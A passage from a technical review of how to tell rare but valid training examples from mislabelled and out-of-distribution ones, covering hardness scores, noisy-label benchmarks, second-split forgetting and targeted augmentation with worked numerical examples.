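Suppose the target distribution is 99% ordinary digits and 1% curled ones, and learning about one kind doesn't help with the other. Suppose also that the error on each kind is inversely proportional to the number of training examples of that kind. A training set of size N with the target's own proportions then gives an average error proportional to 2/N. Raising the share of curled digits to 9% lowers this to 1.2/N, a reduction of 40%, because the model learns much more from the first few curled digits than from the last few ordinary ones. Medvedev,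 Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *Shift is Good* that mismatched proportions can help in many settings, even when the components are unrelated. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015) had already made the general point in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, work out when a model trained on a mixture of two sources learns at a faster rate than a model trained on either source alone. They study linear regression in which both sources have the same true coefficients, and the variance of the k-th feature is k^(−a) in the target and k^(−b) in the other source. If b is smaller than a, the features that hardly vary in the target vary relatively more in the other source, which therefore provides more information about them. The mixture gives a faster rate only if a − b is greater than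 1 and the other dataset grows more slowly than the target dataset, but not too slowly. If the other dataset is too small, it adds information only about features that the target data already cover well. If it is as large as the target dataset, the target data no longer affect the rate.

One of their simulations uses a = 3.2 and b = 1.2. Suppose the second dataset also has n^0.75 examples, which is 1,000 when there are n = 10,000 target examples. By their formulas, a tenfold increase in n then divides the error by 5.9 with target data alone, 5.6 with the other source alone and 7.5 with both.

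They also trained a small language model, with 81.5 million parameters, to predict text from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The additional text came from six other kinds of source, in which words that are rare on StackExchange are relatively more common. The model improved at a faster rate with the mixture than with either source alone when the amount of additional text grew as n^1.25, but not noticeably faster when it grew as n^0.75 or n^1.75. This fits the idea that mixing helps only within a certain range of growth rates, but the linear theory predicts a different range, with exponents below 1.

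Adding correctly labelled examples can still do harm. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) considers datasets in which every label is correct, but someone has added unrepresentative examples after looking at the original ones. It proves that several standard approaches to generalisation, including leave-one-out and ensemble methods, can then fail because the additions depend on the original data.

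### OOD images with labels from the target

The cat labelled 7 is an example of open-set label noise, in which the input belongs to none of the classes but has one of their labels. An ordinary 7 labelled 1 is closed-set noise. In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) found that open-set noise can be harmless, and can even protect a network from closed-set noise. Researchers had generally treated both as harmful.

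Researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 together with up to 300,000 assorted photographs of things outside its ten classes. Each photograph kept the same random label throughout training. When the CIFAR-10 labels were clean, adding a small collection of these photographs lowered accuracy, while adding a large one did almost no harm. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, adding a large collection raised accuracy above that of training on CIFAR-10 alone. Adding randomly labeled images of the ten classes lowered accuracy in both cases.

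Wei and colleagues' first explanation is that memorising the assorted photographs slows the network's memorisation of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10. No pattern connects the photographs to their labels, so the network has to memorise them one at a time. Consistent with this, the training loss on the wrong labels stayed higher when the collection was larger. Memorising a beach photograph as a "frog" also needn't disturb what the network has learned about frogs, whereas a picture of a truck labelled "frog" contradicts thousands of correctly labelled trucks.

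A network eventually memorises fixed labels, so Wei and colleagues then drew a new random label for every photograph in each pass through the data. The network can never fit these labels. In the table, "standard" means training on the flawed CIFAR-10 set alone.

| Flaw in the training set | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy with randomly relabelled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of labels changed to random other classes | 86.9% | 91.1% |
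| 50% of labels changed to random other classes | 69.5% | 82.5% |
| 40% of labels in five classes changed to a similar class | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| 40% of labels changed, depending on the image | 68.4% | 85.4% |
| 40% of images replaced with CIFAR-100 images | 88.5% | 91.5% |

In the last row, where OOD images replaced 40% of the training images, the standard network had an accuracy of 88.5%. In a separate experiment, where 40% of the images had random wrong labels, its accuracy was 77.9%. Both training sets contained the same number of clean examples, so the wrong labels reduced accuracy much more than the OOD images did.

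The gains were smaller for methods that already resist label noise. JoCoR's accuracy, among the strongest of these, rose only from 67.5% to 68.1% on CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, the relabelled photographs raised the standard network's best accuracy from 70.2% to 72.5%.

These results don't show that stray images improve an ordinary dataset. Wei and colleagues paired each batch of CIFAR-10 images with a batch of OOD photographs, so OOD images strongly influenced every training step, whereas 250 strays among 50,000 digits would make up only 0.5% of an average batch. The explanation also depends on the labels being random. A thousand cats all labelled 7 would give the network an easy pattern to learn instead of an impossible task. Wei and colleagues also mention, but didn't test, the case where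 an outside image resembles the class it is labelled as. For the post office, that might be a handwritten letter Z labelled 2. People probably make that mistake more often than they label a cat as a digit, and it could well blur what the network learns about 2s.

### Outlier exposure

Sometimes the purpose of adding OOD data is to teach a model to be unsure about it. Outlier exposure trains a classifier on labelled target examples together with a large set of OOD inputs, and penalises confident predictions on the second set. With k classes, the loss on an OOD input is

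−(1/k) Σⱼ log fⱼ(x)

where fⱼ(x) is the probability that the model gives to class j. For the ten digits, this is lowest, at 2.30, when the model gives each digit a probability of 0.1. If the model is 99% sure that a cat is a 7 and divides the rest evenly among the other digits, the loss is 6.1. After training, a low top probability can serve as a warning that an input is OOD.

This loss equals the average of the ordinary loss over a uniformly random label. Outlier exposure and Wei and colleagues' changing labels therefore push the network in the same direction on average and differ only in the randomness of each step, so comparing them isolates the effect of that randomness. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, accuracy was 77.9% with standard training, 78.1% with outlier exposure, and 86.3% with the changing labels. The protection against wrong labels thus seems to come from the randomness,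 which Wei and colleagues suggest keeps the network from settling into solutions that fit the training set too precisely.

Both methods greatly improved detection. Wei and colleagues set the warning threshold so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images passed. At that threshold, 92% of OOD images also passed after standard training, compared with 25% with outlier exposure and 13% with changing labels. OOD training data can therefore be useful even when they don't improve accuracy on the target.

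When a model is trained to be unsure about OOD examples, how well this works on new kinds of OOD input depends on the examples used. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) derives a bound on a detector's error that includes a term for the difference between the OOD data used in training and the OOD data it is later given. For example, a post office that trained its digit-reading machine to be unsure about cats and beaches would have less reason to trust its response to a restaurant bill, which is full of digits.

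## How well do hardness scores and outlier detectors find each kind?

When nobody has recorded where the training examples came from, people often start by computing a hardness score for each one and inspecting the highest and lowest scorers. The table lists the main scores. In the table, p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, z(j) is the model's logit for class j (its raw output before conversion to a probability), T is the number of epochs (passes through the training data), and φ(x) is the embedding of input x (the list of numbers with which an inner layer represents it).

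| Score | Formula | Hard examples have |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (Data Maps, Data-IQ) | average of p(y) over T epochs | low values |
| Area under the margin (AUM) | average over T epochs of z(y) − max z(j), for j ≠ y | low values |
| EL2N | average over runs of ‖p − y‖ | high values |
| GraNd | average over runs of ‖∇ℓ‖ | high values |
| Variance of gradients (VoG) | spread of each pixel's gradient over training, averaged over pixels | high values |
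| Forgetting | number of changes from a correct to an incorrect prediction | high values |
| Prototypicality | ‖φ(x) − μ_y‖, where μ_y is the average embedding of class y | high values |
| Neighbour disagreement | share of the K nearest embeddings with a different label | high values |
| Mahalanobis distance | √[(φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)], where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance | high values |

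### What the scores measure

An image that the model learns early has an average confidence near 1, and one that it fits only at the end of training has a low average. Data Maps and Data-IQ each add a second number to pick out ambiguous examples. Data Maps uses the variance of p(y) across epochs, while Data-IQ uses the average of p(y)(1 − p(y)). If p(y) stays at 0.5 for one image and alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 for another, their scores are 0 and 0.16 under Data Maps, and 0.25 and 0.09 under Data-IQ. The second image is therefore more ambiguous by the Data Maps score, and the first by the Data-IQ score. Among images with the same average confidence, a higher Data Maps score always means a Data-IQ score that is lower by the same amount.

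AUM also accounts for the highest-scoring other class. A negative value means that, on average, the model scored some other class higher than the recorded one.

EL2N is the length of the error vector. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 1.41 when the model assigns all probability to a wrong class. GraNd is the length of the whole gradient, so it also depends on the size of the activations. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) found that EL2N approximates GraNd well within the first few epochs. VoG measures how much the gradient with respect to the input pixels changes during training, based on the idea that this gradient stabilizes early for typical images.

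An image that the model never learns has a forgetting count of zero, just like one that it learns at once and never forgets. Unless researchers treat these cases separately, an image with a wrong label that the network never predicts looks as easy as the clearest 7. The count also depends on how often researchers check the model's predictions. In *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* (2023), the number of examples with no forgetting events rose by about 26% when the researchers checked every 500 training steps instead of every 50.

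Some distances in an embedding use the label and others ignore it. Prototypicality uses it, so an ordinary 7 labelled 1 should lie far from the centre of the 1s. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) scores each image by the share of its K nearest neighbours that have a different label. K is the square root of the number of images with the same label as the scored image, rounded down, so with 6,000 images labelled 1, K is 77 for the mislabelled 7. If 75 of those 77 neighbours are labelled 7, its score is 0.97. This score ignores how far away the neighbours are, so a cat labelled 7 would get a low score if its nearest neighbours were 7s, however distant. The distance to the K-th neighbour would probably be unusually large for the cat but not for the mislabelled 7.

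Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from the centre of the data, in units of the data's own spread, which may differ by direction. Outliers can be hard to detect this way because they increase that spread, which reduces their measured distance. Among the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the 20 is only 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, because it raises both the mean and the standard deviation. It is 13.6 standard deviations away when the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the other four values alone.

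### Two different digits with the same score

Suppose a half-trained network makes these predictions for the post office's four peculiar images.

| Image | Recorded label | Predicted probabilities | Loss | Margin | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curled 7 | 7 | 0.8 for 2, 0.1 for 7, 0.1 for 1 | 2.30 | −2.08 | 1.21 |
| Ordinary 7 | 1 | 0.8 for 7, 0.1 for 1, 0.1 for 9 | 2.30 | −2.08 | 1.21 |
| Cat | 7 | 0.1 for each digit | 2.30 | 0 | 0.95 |
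| Blurred digit | 7 | 0.5 for 7, 0.5 for 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.71 |

For the curled 7, the error vector has entries of −0.9 for the recorded label, 0.8 for the preferred class and 0.1 for the third. Its length is √(0.81 + 0.64 + 0.01), or 1.21. The ordinary 7 has the same entries in different places, so its error vector is just as long, even though its label is wrong and the curled 7's is right. Any EL2N threshold that removes the mislabeled 7 therefore also removes the rare curled one. The margin and EL2N separate the cat from the two 7s only because the network happens to spread its probability evenly across the classes. If it gave the cat an 80% probability of being a 2, the cat could have the same scores as the 7s.

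Predictions tracked over the course of training may be more informative than a single prediction. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares a harmless mole labelled as melanoma with a hard but correctly labelled mole. Entropy, which measures how widely a prediction is spread over the classes, couldn't reliably tell such images apart. But during training, the network's predictions consistently differed from most wrong labels, while they sometimes matched the labels of hard, correctly labelled images. This difference is less likely to help with a lone curled 7, because the network's predictions may differ from its label just as consistently until the network memorises it.

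EL2N also approximates the memorisation score with little compute. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two. EL2N is therefore useful for finding examples the model must memorise, but Feldman and Zhang had already found that these include both valid and mislabelled examples.

### Five measures that mostly agree

Besides the smallest change that flips an image's predicted class and the effect of further training on held-out data, Carlini and colleagues ranked images by three other measures:

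- how much several models disagree about the image
- how confident those models are, on average, in whichever class each prefers
- how strong a guarantee of differential privacy a model can have and still classify the image reliably.

The five rankings correlated strongly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On the three smaller datasets, the ranking by the change needed to flip an image's class agreed especially well with the ranking by the effect of further training, probably because both depend on how close an image is to the boundary between classes.

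People's judgements also correlated with all five measures. About 400 people assessed over 100,000 images in grids of nine from the same class, picking either the most or the least representative image in each grid. When 50 people saw identical grids, they agreed on the least representative image 80% of the time but on the most representative only 27% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

This agreement is good evidence that the measures have something in common, but not that what they share is a link to an example's origin. Only the privacy measure compares the prediction with the recorded label. Models can therefore be confident about a mislabelled image, and on MNIST they gave most digits, even mislabelled ones, a probability of at least 0.999.

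Disagreements between the measures are more informative, but they don't separate the kinds cleanly either. Carlini and colleagues looked for images on which the models were confident and agreed with each other, but which scored poorly on the other measures. Among Fashion-MNIST's shirts, they found one that looked like a dress, some that looked like shorts, and several that looked like T-shirts, which have their own class. They expect such sets to contain a mix of spurious, mislabelled and ambiguous images.

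Averaging several hardness scores doesn't separate the different kinds of hard example. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) combines learning speed, forgetting, AUM, EL2N and VoG into one number to avoid depending on any single score, but the examples it describes as hard still include mislabelled, ill-posed and atypical ones.

### The H-CAT benchmark

The most extensive comparison is the Hardness Characterization Analysis Toolkit (H-CAT), by Seedat and colleagues. They altered a known share of the images in MNIST or CIFAR-10, trained a network, and checked whether each of 13 scoring methods ranked the altered images as harder than the rest. They repeated this with eight kinds of hardness, two networks, three random seeds and various shares of altered images, for over 14,000 setups.

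Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged images that are altered, and recall is the share of altered images that the method flags. A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUPRC of about the share of all images that are altered. They also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered image ranks as harder than a randomly chosen unaltered one.

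Comparing AUROC with AUPRC can expose mistakes. *LiLAW* (2025) reports that CNLCU-S, a loss-based method, finds wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.94 and an AUPRC of 0.31 when half the labels are wrong. The same ranking can't produce both values, because an AUROC of 0.94 would require an AUPRC of at least about 0.83. A perfectly reversed ranking has an AUPRC of 0.31, so the score may have been read in opposite directions for the two measures.

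H-CAT's scores detected uniform mislabelling and far-OOD images much more easily than instance-dependent mislabelling and atypical images. The difference between the two kinds of mislabelling makes sense, because a random wrong label usually contradicts a confident prediction by the network, whereas people tend to mislabel images that are also difficult for the network.

Data Maps, Data-IQ and AUM had the best AUPRC overall, and the differences between methods of the same type were not statistically significant. GraNd and similar methods did fairly well when few images were altered but fell behind when more were. Every type of method got worse as the share of altered images approached one half, even though a random ranking's AUPRC rises with that share. Seedat and colleagues therefore recommend these scores only when hard examples are a small part of the data. They found similar patterns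 on a set of chest X-rays that several radiologists had checked.

They recommend distance-based methods mainly for shifts in the inputs rather than wrong labels, but they also describe one of these methods, prototypicality, as very strong on instance-dependent wrong labels.

The most successful scores were also among the most stable when Seedat and colleagues retrained the network on the same data. Gradient and forgetting scores changed more. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), two runs' estimates of how fast each image was forgotten also agreed only partly, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59 for networks of the same design and 0.19 to 0.30 for different designs. The estimates came from curves that fitted the data poorly, which may account for some of the disagreement. Averaging over runs helps, but *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) notes that the computation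 required limits the number of runs for large models.

*Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) confirmed most of the original paper's results, but not those for GraNd scores computed before training begins.

### What H-CAT counts as hard

H-CAT's atypical images are shifted or magnified copies of ordinary ones and could equally count as near OOD, so the poor results for them are weak evidence about naturally rare examples.

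The altered images also aren't rare, since they make up 5% to 25% of the training set. In MNIST, that is up to 15,000 shifted digits. A network can learn a pattern from that many examples, whereas the post office's curled 7 was the only one of its kind. If the network learns to read shifted digits easily, a score that ranks them as easy is right about their hardness, but H-CAT counts it as a failure.

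H-CAT can also underrate a score, because it counts naturally unusual examples, such as MNIST's 1s with serifs and CIFAR-10's birds against blue skies, as ordinary unless the researchers altered them. A score that ranks these examples as hard loses precision, even though a user might want to find them.

The range of shares also differed between kinds, which complicates comparisons. Shares ran from 10% to 50% for mislabelled and near-OOD images, but from 5% to 25% for far-OOD and atypical images. AUPRC is easier to compare between kinds at shares in both ranges, such as 10% and 20%.

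The main limitation is that most of the experiments test one kind of hard example at a time against unaltered images. A score could separate the two perfectly in every such test and still give a cat and a curled 7 the same value. One experiment combined two kinds, but in the same images, which were both near OOD and mislabelled. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that neither the scores nor H-CAT can identify which kind of hardness a dataset contains.

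### Wrong labels from real annotators

Later benchmarks support H-CAT's finding that realistic label errors are harder to detect than random ones. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) had each method flag exactly as many images as there were wrong labels, so for every wrong label a method missed, it flagged a correctly labelled image instead. The table compares last-epoch loss with the most consistently successful method, a margin computed from probabilities averaged over training.

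| Dataset | Wrong labels | Missed by last-epoch loss | Missed by averaged margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 50% | 8.5% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, each class confused with one other | 20% | 13.3% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote of three people | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst of three people's labels | 40% | 15.8% | 12.6% |
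| Clothing1M | 38% | 32.3% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N | 19% | 43.8% | 35.1% |

CIFAR-10N contains the CIFAR-10 images with labels from paid annotators. When each image was given the worst of its three labels, the averaged margin missed about twice as many errors as it did when the errors were random, whether the random errors affected 20% or 50% of the labels. With labels chosen by majority vote, it would miss about 1,050 of the 4,500 wrong labels in a set of 50,000 images and flag the same number of correctly labelled images.

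The margin's advantage was largest when the wrong labels confused each class with just one other. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels wrong in this way, the last-epoch loss missed 49% of the wrong labels, while the averaged margin missed 18%. In such cases the network tends to put most of its probability on one competing class, but the loss doesn't depend on how probability is divided among the classes other than the labeled one.

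Human labeling errors are hard to find partly because they cluster on difficult images. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) examined CIFAR-10H, another set of human labels for CIFAR-10 images. About 62% of the wrong labels were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators chose the true class, compared with 10% of the right labels. The paper's method found only 11% to 18% of the wrong labels on those images, but 39% of the wrong labels on other images.

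Detectors of mislabeled examples can also give low trust scores to rare examples that are labeled correctly. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) used small classes as a stand-in for rare examples and found that detectors gave their labels lower trust scores, on average, than the labels of large classes. Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, reduced this gap. Small classes are only a rough stand-in, since a rare example can belong to a large class.

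### Looking for outliers among gradients

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, look for harmful examples rather than hard ones. They start from the influence function for removing an example zⱼ:

I(zⱼ) = −Σ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(zⱼ)

where the sum covers the training or validation examples z. By their convention, a negative value means that removing the example would help. Computing H⁻¹ is very expensive for a large network, but only the last factor, the example's own gradient, differs between training examples. Chhabra and colleagues therefore drop the other two factors and look for unusual gradients, on the assumption that harmful examples are a small minority. One version flags the longest gradients. Another uses Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that end up alone after only a few splits.

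The dropped factors determine whether an example helps or harms. Two examples with gradients g and −g have opposite influence but gradients of equal length. The curled 7 and the mislabelled 7 would also have last-layer gradients of equal length if their activations were equally strong. The method therefore depends on examples with unusual gradients being mostly harmful, which is plausible in a set with many label errors but not in general.

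Chhabra and colleagues first tested the method on 250 artificial points, 20 of them with flipped labels. Their versions classified 96% to 98% of the points correctly as flipped or not. Most rival methods reached 82%, below the 92% that flagging nothing would have scored. Deleting the points flagged by Isolation Forest and retraining raised accuracy on 100 test points from 90% to 96%. Deleting those flagged by the versions based on gradient length lowered it from 90% to 87%, even though these versions had found the flipped labels slightly more accurately.

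The next test used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, its equivalent with 100 classes, and deleted 5% of the training set.

| Training labels | No deletion | Lowest confidence deleted | Best gradient version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10N, one person's label | 89.2% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst label | 82.3% | 83.7% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-100N | 57.4% | 60.5% | 61.4% |

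Deleting the examples whose recorded labels the model was least confident in gave about 40% to 80% of the best gradient version's gain. No single gradient version was best in every row, so choosing one in advance might give a smaller gain. These tests concern wrong labels and don't measure how many rare, valid examples the method deletes.

### How many examples to flag

A ranking doesn't determine how many examples to delete. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that choosing this number is difficult, and that their method may be less useful on clean data. Deleting a fixed 5% of a perfectly clean set of 50,000 would remove 2,500 valid examples, many of them probably unusual.

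A method that determines how many examples to flag can avoid this. The method in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* flagged only 0.2% of CIFAR-10 images when the labels were clean. With the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N, it removed 5.2% of the images, and 93% of those were mislabelled. Removing them raised accuracy from 94.6% to 96.3%, while removing the same number at random raised it to only 94.7%.

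But methods are harder to compare when each one decides how many images to remove. Chen and colleagues tested a cleaner that combines neighbour disagreement, distance from a cluster centre and a version of EL2N, then divides the images into groups by risk. A redesigned version with more groups seemed to remove about two thirds fewer clean images. This advantage disappeared when every version had to remove the same number of images, because it had come mostly from removing fewer images overall.

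Their results also show that a method can rank images well and still remove many clean ones. They corrupted 5% of CIFAR-10, giving nine tenths of the corrupted images random wrong labels and replacing the rest with visual outliers. One version had an AUROC of 0.98 and removed 98% of the corrupted images, but also 10% of the clean ones. Because most images were clean, it removed about 4,900 clean images and only 2,460 corrupted ones. It caught 99% of the wrong labels and 89% of the visual outliers. When they corrupted 40% of the images, those figures fell to 94% and 57%.

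Chen and colleagues then checked how many of the wrongly removed clean images were difficult, meaning among the hardest 20% of images with the same label. At 5% corruption, difficult images made up 53% of the clean images removed but at most 21% of all clean images. At 40% corruption, they made up only 0.1% of the clean images removed. The definition could explain much of that drop, because when 40% of images are corrupted, they can fill nearly all of the hardest 20%, leaving hardly any clean images that count as difficult.

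## What further test separates rare examples from mislabelled and out-of-distribution ones?

A curled 7 and an ordinary 7 labelled 1 can have the same loss, margin and EL2N, but further training should affect them differently. Thousands of correctly labelled ordinary 7s train the network against the wrong label, while few other digits affect its prediction for the curled 7. Several tests therefore change something about the training and record how the network's prediction for each example changes. These tests are good at finding wrong labels on common kinds of image, but telling a rare example from an out-of-distribution one usually still requires someone who knows what the target distribution includes.

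### Second-split forgetting

Maini and colleagues randomly split the training set in half. They train a network on the first half until it predicts the recorded label of every example, including the mislabelled ones. They then continue training it on the second half alone, checking its predictions for the first half after each epoch. An example's learning time is the epoch in the first stage after which the network always predicts its recorded label. Its forgetting time is the epoch in the second stage after which the network never predicts that label.

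In CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed at random, the network learned many mislabelled images at the same time as correctly labelled ones, but forgot them much faster. It retained a large share of the correctly labelled images throughout. In a merged set of MNIST digits and the more complex CIFAR-10 photographs, the network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled images, but rarely forgot them. The test also works on text. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on sentences from film reviews and list ten that it had forgotten by the third epoch. All ten were mislabelled; "Lacks depth", for example, was labelled positive.

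The evidence on rare examples is weaker. In artificial data, the network forgot them slowly. For natural images, Maini and colleagues used CIFAR-100's 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses ranging from about 500 to 32 images. The network learned small subclasses later, but forgetting time was only weakly related to subclass size. But even the smallest subclass had about 16 images in each half, so the network kept seeing similar images in the second stage, and the experiment doesn't show what happens to a lone image like the curled 7.

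### Why wrong labels go first

Maini and colleagues explain the pattern with a linear model that has two classes, +1 and −1. Each group of examples has its own k input features, which average μ for members of that group and zero for everyone else, plus noise. An example's margin is its label times the model's output, so a positive margin means that the model predicts the recorded label. During the second stage, the margins of a mislabelled example from a common group and of a correctly labelled rare example are roughly

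mislabelled: M − kμ²S + noise

rare: M + noise

where M is the margin left over from the first stage, and S is the total weight that the second stage has given to examples from the mislabelled example's true group. Each of those examples shares k features with the mislabelled one but has the opposite label, so it pushes the margin down. The rare example shares no features with anything in the second half, so on average nothing pushes its margin either way.

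For instance, if M is 5 and kμ²S has reached 10, the average margins are −5 and 5. Maini and colleagues prove that at about this point the model very probably no longer predicts the mislabelled example's wrong label but still predicts the rare example's label, provided there are enough input features and a fixed share of them carry the signal.

The difference disappears if the second stage continues indefinitely, because the first half then no longer has any influence. The model gives the mislabelled example its true label and can only guess the rare example's label, with about a 50% chance of being right. It still classifies complex examples correctly, because the second half contains others from the same groups.

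The proof assumes that the mislabelled example belongs to a common group. When Maini and colleagues simulated wrong labels in rare groups, the model forgot the mislabelled examples about as slowly as the correctly labelled rare ones. A curled 7 labelled 1 would therefore look like any other rare digit, because the second half has almost no curled 7s from which the model could learn the correct label.

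### Results and settings

The table gives each score's AUROC (0.5 is chance) for finding mislabelled images when 10% of labels were wrong. Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
| Cumulative accuracy in the first stage | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Cumulative confidence in the first stage | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
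| Forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting time combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

Cumulative confidence did better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and cumulative accuracy did better on CIFAR-100, although Maini and colleagues write that forgetting time outperforms the alternatives on every dataset. The combination was the best of these five scores on all three datasets, so the second stage adds information. On CIFAR-10, though, the combination beats cumulative confidence alone by only 0.011.

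Forgetting speed has a clearer advantage over learning speed for choosing which images to remove. When CIFAR-10 contained wrong labels, Maini and colleagues raised test accuracy by removing the most quickly forgotten images and retraining. Removing the last-learned images did little better than removing images at random, and as they removed more, accuracy fell well below what random removal gave. The last-learned images therefore seem to include many that the network needs. With clean labels, removing the quickly forgotten images still did less harm than random removal.

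The test is sensitive to the learning rate in the second stage. If the rate is very low, a large network can fit the second half while barely changing its parameters, so it forgets almost nothing and the examples can't be told apart. A very high rate may make training diverge, and the network then forgets nearly everything. Maini and colleagues could usually reuse the rate from the first stage, but they divided it by ten for CIFAR-100.

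With a suitable learning rate, the results are fairly stable. Forgetting times had a correlation of 0.81 between runs with different random seeds, compared with 0.52 for learning times. Between network designs, forgetting times had a correlation of 0.63 overall and 0.85 among the images that the networks forgot first. With the Adam optimiser, the network learned mislabelled and correctly labelled images at about the same time, but forgetting time still separated them.

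### The gap for unrelated images

The formula for the rare example requires only that the second half contain nothing similar. The example doesn't have to come from the target distribution or have the right label. The cat labelled 7 meets that condition at least as well as the curled 7 does, so the test should fail to separate them. This is an inference from the linear model, as Maini and colleagues ran no experiment with unrelated images like the cat. If it holds, the test wouldn't separate the 618 lone images in the earlier example, and a lone image would still have a 40% chance of being OOD. Using verified digits as the second half wouldn't help either, since ordinary digits wouldn't contradict the label of either image.

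The test can catch OOD images that resemble the target images closely enough to conflict with them. Maini and colleagues trained on 50,000 artificial images imitating CIFAR-10 and labelled by another network, and could use real CIFAR-10 photographs as the second half. Removing the most easily forgotten images improved accuracy on real photographs by up to 10% when the artificial images came from DCGAN, an older image generator. The gain was under 2% for images from DDPM, a better generator.

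The opposite mistake is also possible, because the second half can contradict a valid label. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the first images it forgot included horses against blue backgrounds and planes against green ones. The network had evidently learned to rely on the background, and most images in the second half reinforced that reliance. Deleting the quickly forgotten images would remove examples that could correct it.

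### Comparing learning curves with known cases

Another approach is to compare an unknown example with examples whose kind is known. In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) add a "probe" of 250 training examples for each kind, including typical images, atypical images, images with added noise and images with random labels. They record the loss of every example after each epoch and find the 20 probe examples whose loss curves are closest to that of the unknown example. They then classify the unknown example as the most common kind among those 20.

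On new ImageNet probes of known kind, this test was right about 82% of the time for the four kinds that were easiest to separate. Accuracy fell to about 78% when OOD images and random labels were included. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the drop to those two kinds, whose loss curves overlap. The overlap makes sense if a network has to memorise both.

Their accuracy on atypical images is harder to interpret. For the atypical probes, they chose the images that networks were least likely to classify correctly when not trained on them. In ImageNet, those probably include natural label errors as well as valid rare images. Planting examples can also change what they are meant to measure. If the post office added 250 curled 7s as a probe, curled 7s would no longer be rare, and the network would learn them as an ordinary pattern.

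Changing the trained network directly also picks out atypical examples along with ones that look mislabelled. *Task arithmetic* treats the change that training makes to a network's parameters as a vector that one can add or subtract. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) finds such a vector by training a network on data with random wrong labels, then subtracts more and more of it from a network trained on the original MNIST or CIFAR-100 data. Of the first 64 training images whose predictions moved away from their labels, many looked mislabelled or ambiguous, and the rest were atypical.

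### Targeted augmentation

If a rare example is hard because the network has seen too few like it, training on more variants of it should make it easier. More variants of a mislabelled image should help less, since the rest of the data still contradict the label. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, test this with augmentation, which creates variants of an image by flipping or slightly cropping it. They augment every image for three epochs, then only the 20% of images whose recorded labels currently have the lowest probability.

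Their training sets contained 20% images with shuffled labels, 20% atypical images and 60% typical ones. In one version, the atypical images appeared once and the typical ones twice. In the other, the atypical images were the 20% least consistent with the rest of the dataset.

D'souza and colleagues found that, without augmentation, the probabilities of atypical and mislabelled images overlapped more as training went on, until the two groups could not be separated by rank. When they augmented every image, the atypical ones rose in the ranking and the mislabelled ones mostly stayed at the bottom, although the network began to memorise the mislabelled images late in training. Targeted augmentation kept the two groups apart throughout training, but its effect on test accuracy was mixed.

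| Atypical images | Dataset | No augmentation | All images augmented | Hardest 20% augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appear once, not twice | CIFAR-10 | 60.7% | 67.7% | 83.1% |
| Appear once, not twice | CIFAR-100 | 36.7% | 54.3% | 48.8% |
| Least consistent | CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 77.0% | 85.4% |
| Least consistent | CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 60.4% | 56.4% |

The 20% cut-off happened to equal the share of mislabelled images. Once the network had learned the atypical images, most of the augmentation would have gone to the mislabelled ones, making them harder to memorise. The two groups might be harder to separate if the cut-off differed from the share of mislabelled images, which is unknown in practice.

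This test probably has the same gap as second-split forgetting. Cropped versions of the cat are still cats labelled 7, and no digit looks enough like them to conflict with that label. The network could therefore learn them as readily as variants of the curled 7. D'souza and colleagues define noisy examples to include corrupted inputs, but their noisy set contains only images with shuffled labels. Variants of one image also can't replace new examples, since every crop of the curled 7 has the same curl.

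### Filters that keep hard examples

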